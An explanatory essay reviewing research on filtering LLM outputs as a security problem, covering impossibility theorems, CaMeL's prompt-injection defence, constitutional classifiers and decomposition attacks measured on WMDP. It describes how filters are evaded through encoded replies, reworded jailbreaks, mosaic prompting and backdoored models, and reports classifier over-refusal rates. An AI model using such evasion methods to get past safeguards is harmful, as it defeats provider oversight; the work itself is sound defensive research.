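# LLM Censorship as a Security Problem: The Arguments of Glukhov, Shumailov, Papernot and Colleagues

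## What the authors mean by censorship and by a security problem

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Companies that offer LLMs want them to answer almost anything but withhold some things, such as working malware or help with building a weapon. They use safety training, which changes the model itself so that it tends to refuse such requests, and filters, which sit outside the model and check the text that goes in or comes out. Researchers have repeatedly got past both. From 2023 on, a group at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford asked whether better engineering could fix the filters, and concluded that there is a limit on what any filter can do.

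The group uses "censorship" to mean filtering by a provider, not by the state. The provider's rule lets permitted text through and replaces any other text.

David Glukhov, the first author throughout, is a doctoral student in Nicolas Papernot's lab in Toronto. Ilia Shumailov came from computer security. He did his doctorate at Cambridge under the security engineer Ross Anderson and held a fellowship at Oxford when the work began. Yarin Gal of Oxford and Vardan Papyan of Toronto were their co-authors on the July 2023 preprint. *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) states in its abstract that censorship "should be treated as a security problem".

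A year later the same five authors presented a revised version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a new title. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) kept the theorems but now called for "new definitions and approaches to censorship" and offered "an initial attempt" at a remedy. Both parts of the remedy were already in the preprint's appendices, and Shumailov's plain-language summary, *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), had already called them an initial step. The revision did add a concession that the worst cases in the undecidability argument may be ones that attackers cannot reliably find, and that the AI safety field has never made clear whether it wants guarantees at all. This version is more defensible. Calling censorship a security problem does not solve it, since security has many unsolved problems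 of its own.

The follow-up appeared in July 2024, after Ziwen Han had joined the authors and Gal was no longer among them. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) shifted the focus from what a filter can recognise to what a person can infer from the answers. The paper had that title by its revision of 30 October 2024, before it was published at ICLR 2025, another major conference. Papernot's lab still lists it under an earlier title, *A False Sense of Safety*, on the page *David Glukhov*.

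### The filter as a function

The definition is short. Let Σ be the set of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and Σ* the set of all strings that one can build from them. The provider chooses a permissible set P, a subset of Σ*. A censorship mechanism is then a function f:

f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is some string in P.

For example, the provider of a cooking assistant might permit only texts about food. Then f returns a soup recipe unchanged but replaces a stock tip with "I can only help with cooking", which is itself in P. Every output of f is permissible by construction, so the only difficulty is deciding whether x is in P.

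Providers can apply such a function to the user's prompt, to the model's reply, or to both, with a different P for each. Some of the authors' results apply only to output filters.

How the provider draws the boundary of P matters more. Semantic censorship restricts text by its meaning or effect, for example by forbidding replies that explain how to do something harmful. Syntactic censorship restricts the form of the text, for example by forbidding any word on a given list. Most filters at the time were semantic and used another language model to judge the text. OpenAI, for example, trained its moderation model to recognise eleven kinds of undesirable content. A syntactic rule is much easier to check, but a word list is easy to evade because a misspelt word usually keeps its meaning.

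Glukhov and colleagues exclude safety training from their definition of censorship because it trains the model to limit its own output, with no separate mechanism to check the result. They also exclude methods that read the model's internal activations, which they regard as imperfect proxies for the content of the text, and "global" filters, which evaluate the prompt and reply together. The function f receives only one string, with no record of who is asking or what that person asked before. In mosaic prompting, a user exploits this limit by collecting permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembling them into something forbidden.

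### Guarantees and averages

Machine-learning researchers usually run a classifier on a test set and report the share of cases it gets right. That share predicts future performance well as long as future inputs resemble the test set, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each rewording is an independent draw, someone who tries 100 rewordings gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 rewordings, the probability is above 99%.

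A security researcher therefore begins by writing down the policy that must hold, then what the opponent knows and can do, and then tries to show that no opponent within those limits can break the policy. Glukhov and colleagues also invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, by which a defence should hold even when the opponent knows how it works. A filter that is safe only while its rules stay secret does not meet this standard.

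Guarantees are hard to provide, and many harms don't require them. A provider who wants fewer insults in customer chats can accept a system that works well on average. Glukhov and colleagues demand guarantees for high-risk cases, such as information that threatens national security, where a single successful attack may be enough to do the damage. Their argument is strongest in those cases and weakens as the harm from a single failure decreases.

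### A vetted list with blanks

The first remedy in the appendices is a very strict form of syntactic censorship, which the authors call prompt templates. The provider lists the forms a text may take, rather than the content it may not contain. A template is a sequence of tokens T = (t₁, …, tₙ) in which each tᵢ is either an ordinary token or a named blank that points to content the system stores outside the model.

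Glukhov and colleagues give the example of an email assistant. Suppose a stranger writes to propose a meeting about the budget and adds a line telling the assistant to forward private mail. A classifier, which may itself be an LLM, matches the message to the closest template on the vetted list, such as "[Sender] asks for a meeting on [Date] at [Time] about [Topic]". Ordinary software then fills in the blanks. The template has no slot for the added instruction, so the program that acts on the summary never receives it.

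That works only if the blanks are safe too, because a free-text [Topic] could reintroduce the instruction. The 2023 version based its guarantee on checking the templates alone. The 2024 version also requires the blanks to take their values from a permitted set, with conventional software handling them separately.

Under that condition, the provider knows that every output belongs to a list that people have examined in full. The authors' impossibility theorem relies on a trick in which a user asks for the answer in encoded form. That trick almost certainly fails here too, because the encoded text would have to match a template. But a classifier can still pick the wrong template and produce a permitted summary that is false.

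The method removes most of what makes an LLM useful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it rejects many safe texts. If the provider also restricts inputs to templates and makes generation deterministic, a lookup table could replace the model. Such an assistant can book a meeting but not draft a letter of condolence. The guarantee also covers only one message at a time. To rule out harmful combinations, the provider would have to check sequences of exchanges, and 50 templates over ten exchanges already produce about 10¹⁷ sequences.

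### Levels of trust

The second remedy governs who may pass information to whom. It borrows from two classic models of access control. The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973 protects secrets: nobody reads above their clearance or writes below it. The Biba model of 1977 turns the rules around to protect integrity, so that nobody reads from less trusted sources or writes to more trusted ones. Glukhov and colleagues mostly follow Biba, because their concern is corrupted instructions. (They remark that one could adapt the rules to secrecy, but the direction they give for that case, access at the same level "or higher", is the integrity rule again.)

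The framework sorts a system into subjects (users and models), tools (a calendar, a code interpreter) and objects (files). A model counts as a tool as well as a subject, since it both gives and carries out instructions, and it cannot reliably tell an instruction from a piece of data. Every component gets a level on a single scale of trust, and four rules follow:

- A tool carries out instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher.
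- A subject requests data only from files at its own level or higher, and instructs only tools at its own level. Tools, too, read only from files at their own level or higher.
- Subjects and tools write only to files at their own level or lower.
- A subject creates files and tools only at its own level or lower.

Under these rules, information flows only downward. A stranger's email sits at a low level, so its text can't trigger a trusted tool or change a trusted file, however clever the wording. This works without anyone judging what the email means, but it depends on someone assigning the levels correctly.

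The rules also prevent a trusted assistant from reading a stranger's email, which is a large part of what people want an email assistant for. The authors recognize this and use censorship to justify exceptions. A low-level model reads the mail and can pass only a vetted template to the trusted assistant. Exceptions for free-form instructions are harder to justify, because no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The appendices present both remedies as designs, without an implementation or a test.

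### CaMeL

Working systems came from research on prompt injection, the attack in the email example. In this attack, a model follows instructions contained in text that it should treat as data. In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Glukhov and colleagues wrote in their preprint that templates would fit into this "dual-LLM" pattern. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

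Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. In Willison's original pattern, an attacker who had tampered with the notes could still substitute another address. CaMeL prevents this with a custom interpreter that runs the plan and tags each value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and that a policy function checks them before allowing or denying each tool call. If the address came from an untrusted source, the system refuses to send the document or asks the user.

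The approach clearly resembles the 2023 framework, but it now attaches labels to individual values. A trusted plan can therefore pass untrusted data from one step to the next without the planning model reading it, which the older rules did not allow.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later re-runs also found strong security, but a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who also propose their own system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked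 every attack in the completed runs and finished 37.5% of tasks. With them off, it finished 67% to 71%, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. About two thirds of the attacks in that test needed a tool that would never appear in the plan, so the split between the models was generally enough to stop them.

CaMeL has drawbacks besides its policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which Shumailov co-wrote, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested groups of cooperating agents on five models with the policies switched off. The average rate of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planner must write its whole program before any data arrives, so the program will sometimes be wrong, though better models seem to make this error less often. CaMeL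 also uses more tokens. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as it did with an undefended agent.

CaMeL's protection has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it does not automatically extend from single agents to teams, because one agent can pass untrusted data to another as if it were a user's request. They added a separate channel for such data, which reduced successful attacks to zero. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL loses track of its tags, and note that it has no soundness proof to rule out others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer, but this version is still vulnerable to attackers who manipulate what appears on the screen. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who admires the design, worries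 that users who are constantly asked for approval will end up approving everything.

An attack can succeed even when the agent does what the user asked. For example, a user may tell the agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, after an attacker has replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues point out that to block this payment and still allow honest ones, the agent would have to judge from the meaning of the file's text whether it is suspicious, which is again semantic censorship. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

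They also assume that the user's prompt is trustworthy, as Nikolaou and colleagues state in adopting the same threat model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust among CaMeL's main gaps. The assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to protect its customers' mail and money from strangers, but CaMeL does nothing to stop a user from learning something harmful. If the user asks a dangerous question, CaMeL's plan is simply to answer it, and any refusal has to come from safety training or a filter. The 2024 follow-up paper addresses this case, where the user is the opponent, and proposes "information censorship", a limit on how much a series of answers may reveal.

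## Can a filter judge what a text means?

Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments that a cleverer filter cannot make semantic censorship work. The undecidability argument comes from the theory of computation and concerns programs. The encoding argument concerns encoded text and assumes only that the model follows instructions well.

### What no algorithm can decide

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads a symbol, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Despite this simple design, the machine can run any algorithm an ordinary computer can.

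Some questions about these machines have no general method of solution. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a checker H always got this right. Then someone could write a program that runs H on the program's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts: it loops forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it loops. H is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists. The halting problem is therefore called "undecidable", which means that no single algorithm gets every case right, although the answer is obvious for many individual programs.

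Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result from stopping to behaviour in general. The formal description of what a Turing machine M does is its language L(M), the set of inputs that M accepts. A property of languages is non-trivial if some machines' languages have it and others' lack it. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether L(M) has a given non-trivial property.

Suppose the cooking assistant's provider permits all programs except those that print stock tips (printing stands in for accepting an input). Take any program and write a new one that runs it silently, then prints a stock tip. The new program prints the tip only if the original stops. A filter that judged every such program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

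Glukhov and colleagues define the semantic censorship of programs so that Rice's theorem applies. The provider chooses a set of permitted languages, and the text of a program M belongs to the permissible set P exactly when L(M) is one of those languages. Checking whether a string is a well-formed program is easy, so a filter that could decide membership in P for every string could also decide it for every program, which the theorem rules out.

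The inference is valid, but P as a whole is undecidable because of the programs in it. The argument does not rule out a filter that judges every recipe, letter and essay correctly and errs only on some code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that "our results only imply undecidability for 'programs'", although their summary box refers to text in general. They try to extend the result by treating a prompt full of instructions as a kind of program, whose outcome one can learn only by running the model. But providers do run the model, and because its reply has a maximum length, the run ends and a filter can inspect the result before the user sees it. The extension is more convincing when the model writes software that someone will run later, somewhere else.

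Real computers also have finite memory, and the authors concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to them. A finite machine that receives no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Watching it for long enough would therefore show whether it ever stops, but this could take far too long in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The problem is therefore not provably impossible on real computers, but it is still hard in practice, and the authors cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence.

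A cautious filter is a more serious problem for the argument. The definition of f requires it to return every x in P unchanged, so the filter may not err in either direction. A provider who fears a disaster only needs to let nothing outside P through. Rice's theorem allows a filter that approves the programs it can verify and rejects the rest. Compilers with strict type checks work this way, and they reject some programs that would have run correctly. The provider loses the useful programs that nobody can verify. How much is lost depends on the state of verification tools, which the theorem does not address. The vetted templates of the previous section are the extreme case, in which the provider verifies everything and permits very little.

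### Text in code

The encoding argument does not require infinite machines. It starts from the idea that a forbidden text is still forbidden in translation, at least for someone who reads the language. Let g be a reversible encoding, which maps each string to exactly one string, possibly itself, and let g⁻¹ be the decoding. Under the invariance definition, a filter that must reject a string x must also reject g(x) whenever the recipient knows g⁻¹.

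Glukhov and colleagues next assume that the model, given instructions for any such g on strings up to some length n, can output g(x) in place of its plain answer x. Their Theorem 2.5 states that if the user may have a decoding function unknown to the filter, then P is either empty or all of Σⁿ, the set of all strings up to length n, so the filter must reject either every string or none.

The proof is short enough to work through with four strings, A, B, C and D. Only D is forbidden, so P is {A, B, C}.

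1. The model outputs A, which is in P.
2. Some encoding g swaps A and D and leaves B and C alone. By assumption, the model can apply it.
3. The model's plain answer may therefore have been D, which it wrote as g(D) = A.
4. The user may know the swap and read A as D.
5. By invariance A is forbidden, which contradicts step 1.

The same steps remove B and C, so P is empty. P can also contain all four strings, because if the provider forbids nothing, there is nothing to disguise and no contradiction. An empty P is hardly workable, because f has to replace a rejected text with a permissible one, and even "I can only help with cooking" would be forbidden.

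The weak point is step 5. Invariance applies when the recipient knows the decoding, but the proof shows only that the recipient might know it. The argument therefore needs an added rule that the filter must reject any text that could be a forbidden text in disguise. Someone who demands a guarantee has reason to accept this rule, because a filter that sees only A cannot distinguish an A meant literally from a disguised D. But the impossibility result then comes almost entirely from the rule, since any text can stand for any other under some code, and so no text is safe. Without the rule, whether A is forbidden depends on the conversation, and no fixed set P describes what the provider wants. Shumailov comes close to this reading in his summary, where he suggests that harmfulness may depend more on the intended use than on the content, and this seems the more lasting lesson of the theorem.

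The assumption about the model is also too strong if taken literally. Most encodings of long strings have no description short enough to fit in a prompt. The proof needs only simple swaps, but a user who describes the swap of A and D has to write out D, and so already has it. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers do not know the forbidden text in advance and would need a general-purpose code such as encryption. Such a code turns almost every text into gibberish, which a filter can notice. In a small, now dated demonstration, they had GPT-4-turbo give a dangerous answer in a simple code. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the answer as harmful, but GPT-4 did.

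One way a provider can relax the theorem's conditions is to weigh probabilities. Suppose that among a million conversations in which the model replies A, one is a disguised D. A filter that passes A is then wrong once in a million, which is excellent for most purposes, and the theorem treats this remote possibility like a certainty. But in an attacker's own conversation, the probability that A is a disguised D is 1. The overall error rate is low only because few people try this, so weighing probabilities makes the filter accurate on average but gives no guarantee.

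A provider could also reject unreadable output. This would rarely interfere with everyday conversation, but it would cause more problems for programmers, who have legitimate uses for compressed files and random keys. It stops general-purpose codes, although a sufficiently capable model could hide a message in the word choices of an ordinary-looking letter.

Letting the filter read the prompt helps more. If the user explains the code there, the filter also has the decoding function, and the theorem's main condition fails. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Theorem 2.5 does not apply to such "global" filters, although undecidability and mosaic prompting still do. They also describe ways to keep a code from the filter. The user and model could agree on a key through standard cryptography, even if the filter sees the whole exchange, or the model could have memorised a key that someone planted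 in its training data. Because the provider runs the model, it could in principle still recover the model's copy of the key. Even with the code, a filter needs enough computing power to reverse any transformation the model can apply.

### Filters weaker than the model

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because a large filter would make every reply slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), including the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in size can make a filter fail. The ICLR 2026 version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, adds experiments.

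Their main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of step-by-step computing to solve, however many processors share the work. Cryptographers have good candidates but haven't proved that such puzzles exist.

The theorem for input filters is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts with two properties. The harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones. The result depends on this gap in computing power, because the model has enough time to unlock the harmful prompts and the filter does not.

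The theorem also applies only when the filter has far less computing time than the model. If the model runs for t steps, the theorem covers filters that run for well under t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. With ε = ½ and a model that takes a trillion steps, it would cover filters limited to about a million. The gap is much smaller for a guard model a tenth the size of the main one, so the theorem may not apply to it. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources spent on safety "must match or exceed" those spent on capability, but this is more than they prove, because the theorem rules out very weak filters without showing how strong a filter would have to be.

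Ball and colleagues' result on output filters looks stronger, because it covers the case that Glukhov and colleagues left out, in which the filter has access to both the prompt and the reply. The filter may also use more computing power than the model. They prove that for every model there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's replies to harmful prompts are harmful by that measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies. But the measure of harm, like the second model, is chosen for the proof, and computing it may take far more power than the filter has. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem therefore applies to harm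 that becomes apparent only in the long run, and much less to a text that an expert would recognise as dangerous at a glance.

A mitigation filter can rewrite a prompt as well as reject it. The theorem about these filters is based on watermarking, the practice of hiding a statistical mark in a model's text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden harmful instruction, and a filter limited to those edits fails to remove it. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that rewrites prompts more drastically, but such a filter may change what the user asked.

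All of these theorems state that some bad model exists, so they imply nothing about a fixed, honestly trained model, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their student notes on an MIT lecture by the co-author Greg Gluch. The model in the proof looks for locked messages and obeys them because someone built it that way. The notes call the model and the attacker "collaborating", whereas the paper stresses that no collusion is needed. Both descriptions are fair, because the model has to be malicious but any user can trigger it without sharing a secret with it. In two variants in the 2025 preprint, the model does cooperate with the attacker, through a shared or a public key, and these variants defeat every input filter that runs in polynomial time. The results therefore matter most to an outside auditor who must filter a model from a maker the auditor does not trust, while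 a company that filters its own model is in a better position.

Ordinary models show something similar on a small scale. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safeguards) through two small filters from 2024. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts when they were unencoded and between 66% and 88% when they were encoded, depending on the code. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the unencoded prompts, and four of the five codes raised that to between 87% and 92%. Getting past a filter is also easier than getting a useful answer, but the paper mentions a follow-up attack, inspired by the same idea, that succeeded against production models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

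Ball and colleagues discuss Glukhov and colleagues in the ICLR version of their paper, but not in the main text of the preprint. They write that the earlier paper's examples rely either on undecidability or on a secret shared by user and model, and that time-lock puzzles need neither. This is mostly fair, although in the encoding argument the user can state the code in the prompt, so it is a secret only from a filter that does not read prompts. They add that their construction also defeats the syntactic filters for "suspicious-looking outputs" in the earlier paper's appendix. But the appendix actually proposes the list of vetted templates, and those appear to survive, because hiding a message requires a large and varied supply of innocent text, which a short list of templates does not provide.

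### Classifiers in use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how its own filters perform. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two language models as filters, one for prompts and one for replies. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a model generate training examples from it. They also trained the prompt filter to block requests for coded replies, the technique that Theorem 2.5 depends on.

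To test a prototype they invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours nobody obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, against 14% for the model without classifiers, but only in automated tests, not in the human trial that the prototype went through. A bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next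 generation constitutional classifiers*.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with how attackers had beaten the older filters. Some had scattered a request among harmless fragments. Others had made the model disguise its reply so that nobody could understand it without the prompt, which is the encoding argument in practice. The new classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, which is the remedy that Theorem 2.5 leaves open. This change alone roughly halved the rate of serious breaches per attempt. The final system also checks the model's internal activations. This check uses very little compute, screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier.

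Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get this system to answer eight questions. They found one method that worked on more than five of them and none that worked on all eight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, including any it was right to flag. It used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the drop from 0.38% suggests, because the previous generation's rate was 0.073% in the paper's own comparison. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and much effort.

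Averages over all traffic also don't show who gets refused. A biologist triggers a biology filter far more often than someone asking about holidays. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still blocked dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

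These results are compatible with the theorems. The theorems cover the worst case and prove that some code or some model defeats any filter of a given kind, while a test shows only that particular people did not find such a code for one model in a limited time. Real codes also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that disguise requests and replies, and Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. Opus 4 was far from able to encode any answer perfectly, as the theorems assume, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that less damaging ones exist. The classifiers also no longer meet the theorems' conditions. They refuse some harmless requests, evaluate prompts and replies together, and use the model's internal state, which Ball and colleagues argue is necessary.

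None of this is a guarantee. One serious breach in 198,000 attempts is a low rate, but an attacker can automate attempts. The provider can watch for new methods, ban accounts and retrain the filter. Anthropic retrained its filter in mid-2026, after one jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. The new classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure applies to a method that Anthropic already knew about.

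Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, remove the capability gap between filter and model by having Claude judge each conversation immediately after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. The assessment comes after the reply, so it detects misuse but does not prevent it. Marinov and Fitzgerald also point out that an attacker might fool an equally powerful filter with inputs designed for it.

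The testers who did best against the 2025 prototype mostly reworded forbidden questions, without using any code, until the questions looked innocent and the system answered them. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because the grading rewarded long replies full of general technical detail.

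## How permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could miss what several texts reveal together, because it would judge them one at a time. Suppose a company lets its staff look up average salaries but never one person's pay. An employee learns that the ten people in a department earn 50,000 on average, and then that the nine of them other than Maria earn 48,000 on average. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 432,000, so the employee can work out that Maria earns 68,000, even though both answers followed the company's rule.

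### Pieces and structure

Glukhov and colleagues describe mosaic prompting with the formula w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where w is the forbidden text, e₁ to eₙ are pieces the provider permits, and S is the structure, the rule for combining them. In the salary example, the pieces are the two averages and S is the arithmetic.

The argument starts from the claim that any complex text can be broken into simpler parts, and eventually into letters. A provider has to permit the simplest parts, because almost every useful text contains them. A user can ask for the parts in separate conversations, through different accounts or from different companies' models. Each filter checks only one part, not the forbidden text the parts form, so it has no grounds to reject anything. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform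 a harmless-looking task and together poison someone.

Unlike Theorem 2.5, this argument holds even if the filter classifies every text correctly, so it applies to syntactic filters as well as semantic ones. It usually applies to input filters too, because a prompt that asks for a permitted text is normally permitted itself.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that even an output filter that allows only two different replies can let any text through. Each reply can carry one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and enough bits spell out any text. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 replies. With a thousand permitted replies, each one carries about ten bits and the same page takes about 1,600. The result assumes that no input filter blocks the user's instructions and that the model cooperates, so it doesn't apply to a model whose safety training makes it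 refuse. It also doesn't apply if the provider restricts prompts to vetted templates, since the user then has no way to give the instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that mosaic prompting is not always possible, because the user must already know S and which pieces to ask for. Anyone can get the letters of the alphabet from a model, but the user would have to know a forbidden text already to arrange the letters into it. They conclude that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

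The alphabet and the two-reply filter differ in where the information comes from. In the alphabet example, S contains all of it and the user learns nothing, while in the filter example S is trivial and the model supplies everything. Maria's colleague is close to the second case, since the subtraction is easy and the averages supply most of the information. A chemist who asks a model to convert some units is close to the first. The formula applies equally to all four cases, so it can't show how much a model's answers contribute to a particular harm. That requires measuring what the user learned.

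### Two kinds of opponent

In their 2025 paper, Glukhov and colleagues propose such a measure, starting by distinguishing two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each prompt has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no prompt ever scores 1. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both attacks of this kind.

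An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, and succeeds to the extent that the model's replies raise their confidence in that answer. By this measure Maria's colleague succeeds completely, although they would fail as a security adversary because the system never printed her salary. Glukhov and colleagues took the idea from privacy research. People who released datasets used to remove the names and consider the data anonymous, until others identified individuals by combining the remaining data with outside information.

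Most tests of safeguards report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces something that a judge considers forbidden. This measure suits a security adversary but misses an inferential one, because it scores each reply separately and doesn't measure what several replies reveal together. It can also count a reply as a success when it breaks the provider's policy but gives the attacker no information, and it doesn't account for what the attacker already knew.

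### Measuring the leak

Impermissible information leakage (IIL) needs a question with a known correct answer. One model, the questioner, assigns a probability to that answer before it has asked the target model anything (p_before) and again after reading the target's replies (p_after). The leakage is then

IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

The logarithm alone measures the relative change in belief. If belief in the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio is 9 and its natural logarithm is about 2.20. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives the same ratio and logarithm, but the questioner still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by p_after gives about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Glukhov and colleagues also considered comparing the questioner's accuracy before and after, but rejected this as too coarse because it ignores changes in confidence.

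But the weighting also means that misleading replies lower IIL only slightly. If the questioner's belief in the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1, IIL is −0.22. Suppose that belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on half the questions and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on the other half. The average IIL is then 0.88, which looks like a serious leak, although the questioner knows no more overall than it did at the start. The paper's second measure has a similar flaw, because it counts the share of initially wrong answers that became right but ignores right answers that became wrong. The coarser comparison of accuracy would catch this.

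IIL also depends heavily on the starting point. A questioner that guesses among four options gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25, and a rise to 0.9 scores 1.15. A questioner that starts at 0.001, because it is confident in a wrong option, scores 6.12 for the same final probability, though both end up equally well informed. The score therefore depends on both the questioner and the target, and Glukhov and colleagues caution against using it to rank questioners.

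### The experiment

The questions came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote 4,157 questions about "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information and removed anything sensitive. Glukhov and colleagues kept only the questions that either of two safety filters, Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma, flagged as dangerous. This left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. They also skipped a question when the questioner was already almost certain of one option.

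The targets were four open-weight models from 2024, each with about 70 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, a Llama with extra refusal training, and a Llama with unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Three much smaller models acted as questioners, with at most six exchanges per question. Safety filters checked the exchanges, and whenever a filter flagged one, the questioner received no reply.

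In a decomposition attack, the questioner breaks the forbidden question into simpler ones, asks the target model each one separately and combines the answers. Decomposition leaked more information on average than PAIR, a 2023 jailbreak method in which another model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. Decomposition also set off the filters less often and took less time.

The published paper shows these results as charts. The October 2024 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues has exact figures, but for an earlier, smaller experiment without the cybersecurity questions. The table gives the average leakage with its standard error and the average number of alarms per attack.

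| Questioner and method | IIL, biology | IIL, chemistry | Alarms, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama-8B, decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama-8B, PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

A single question scores 0.95 if belief rises from 25% to 81%, and 0.28 if it rises from 25% to 46%. Three of the four differences between the methods are statistically significant. The exception is Mistral-7B on chemistry (p = 0.32).

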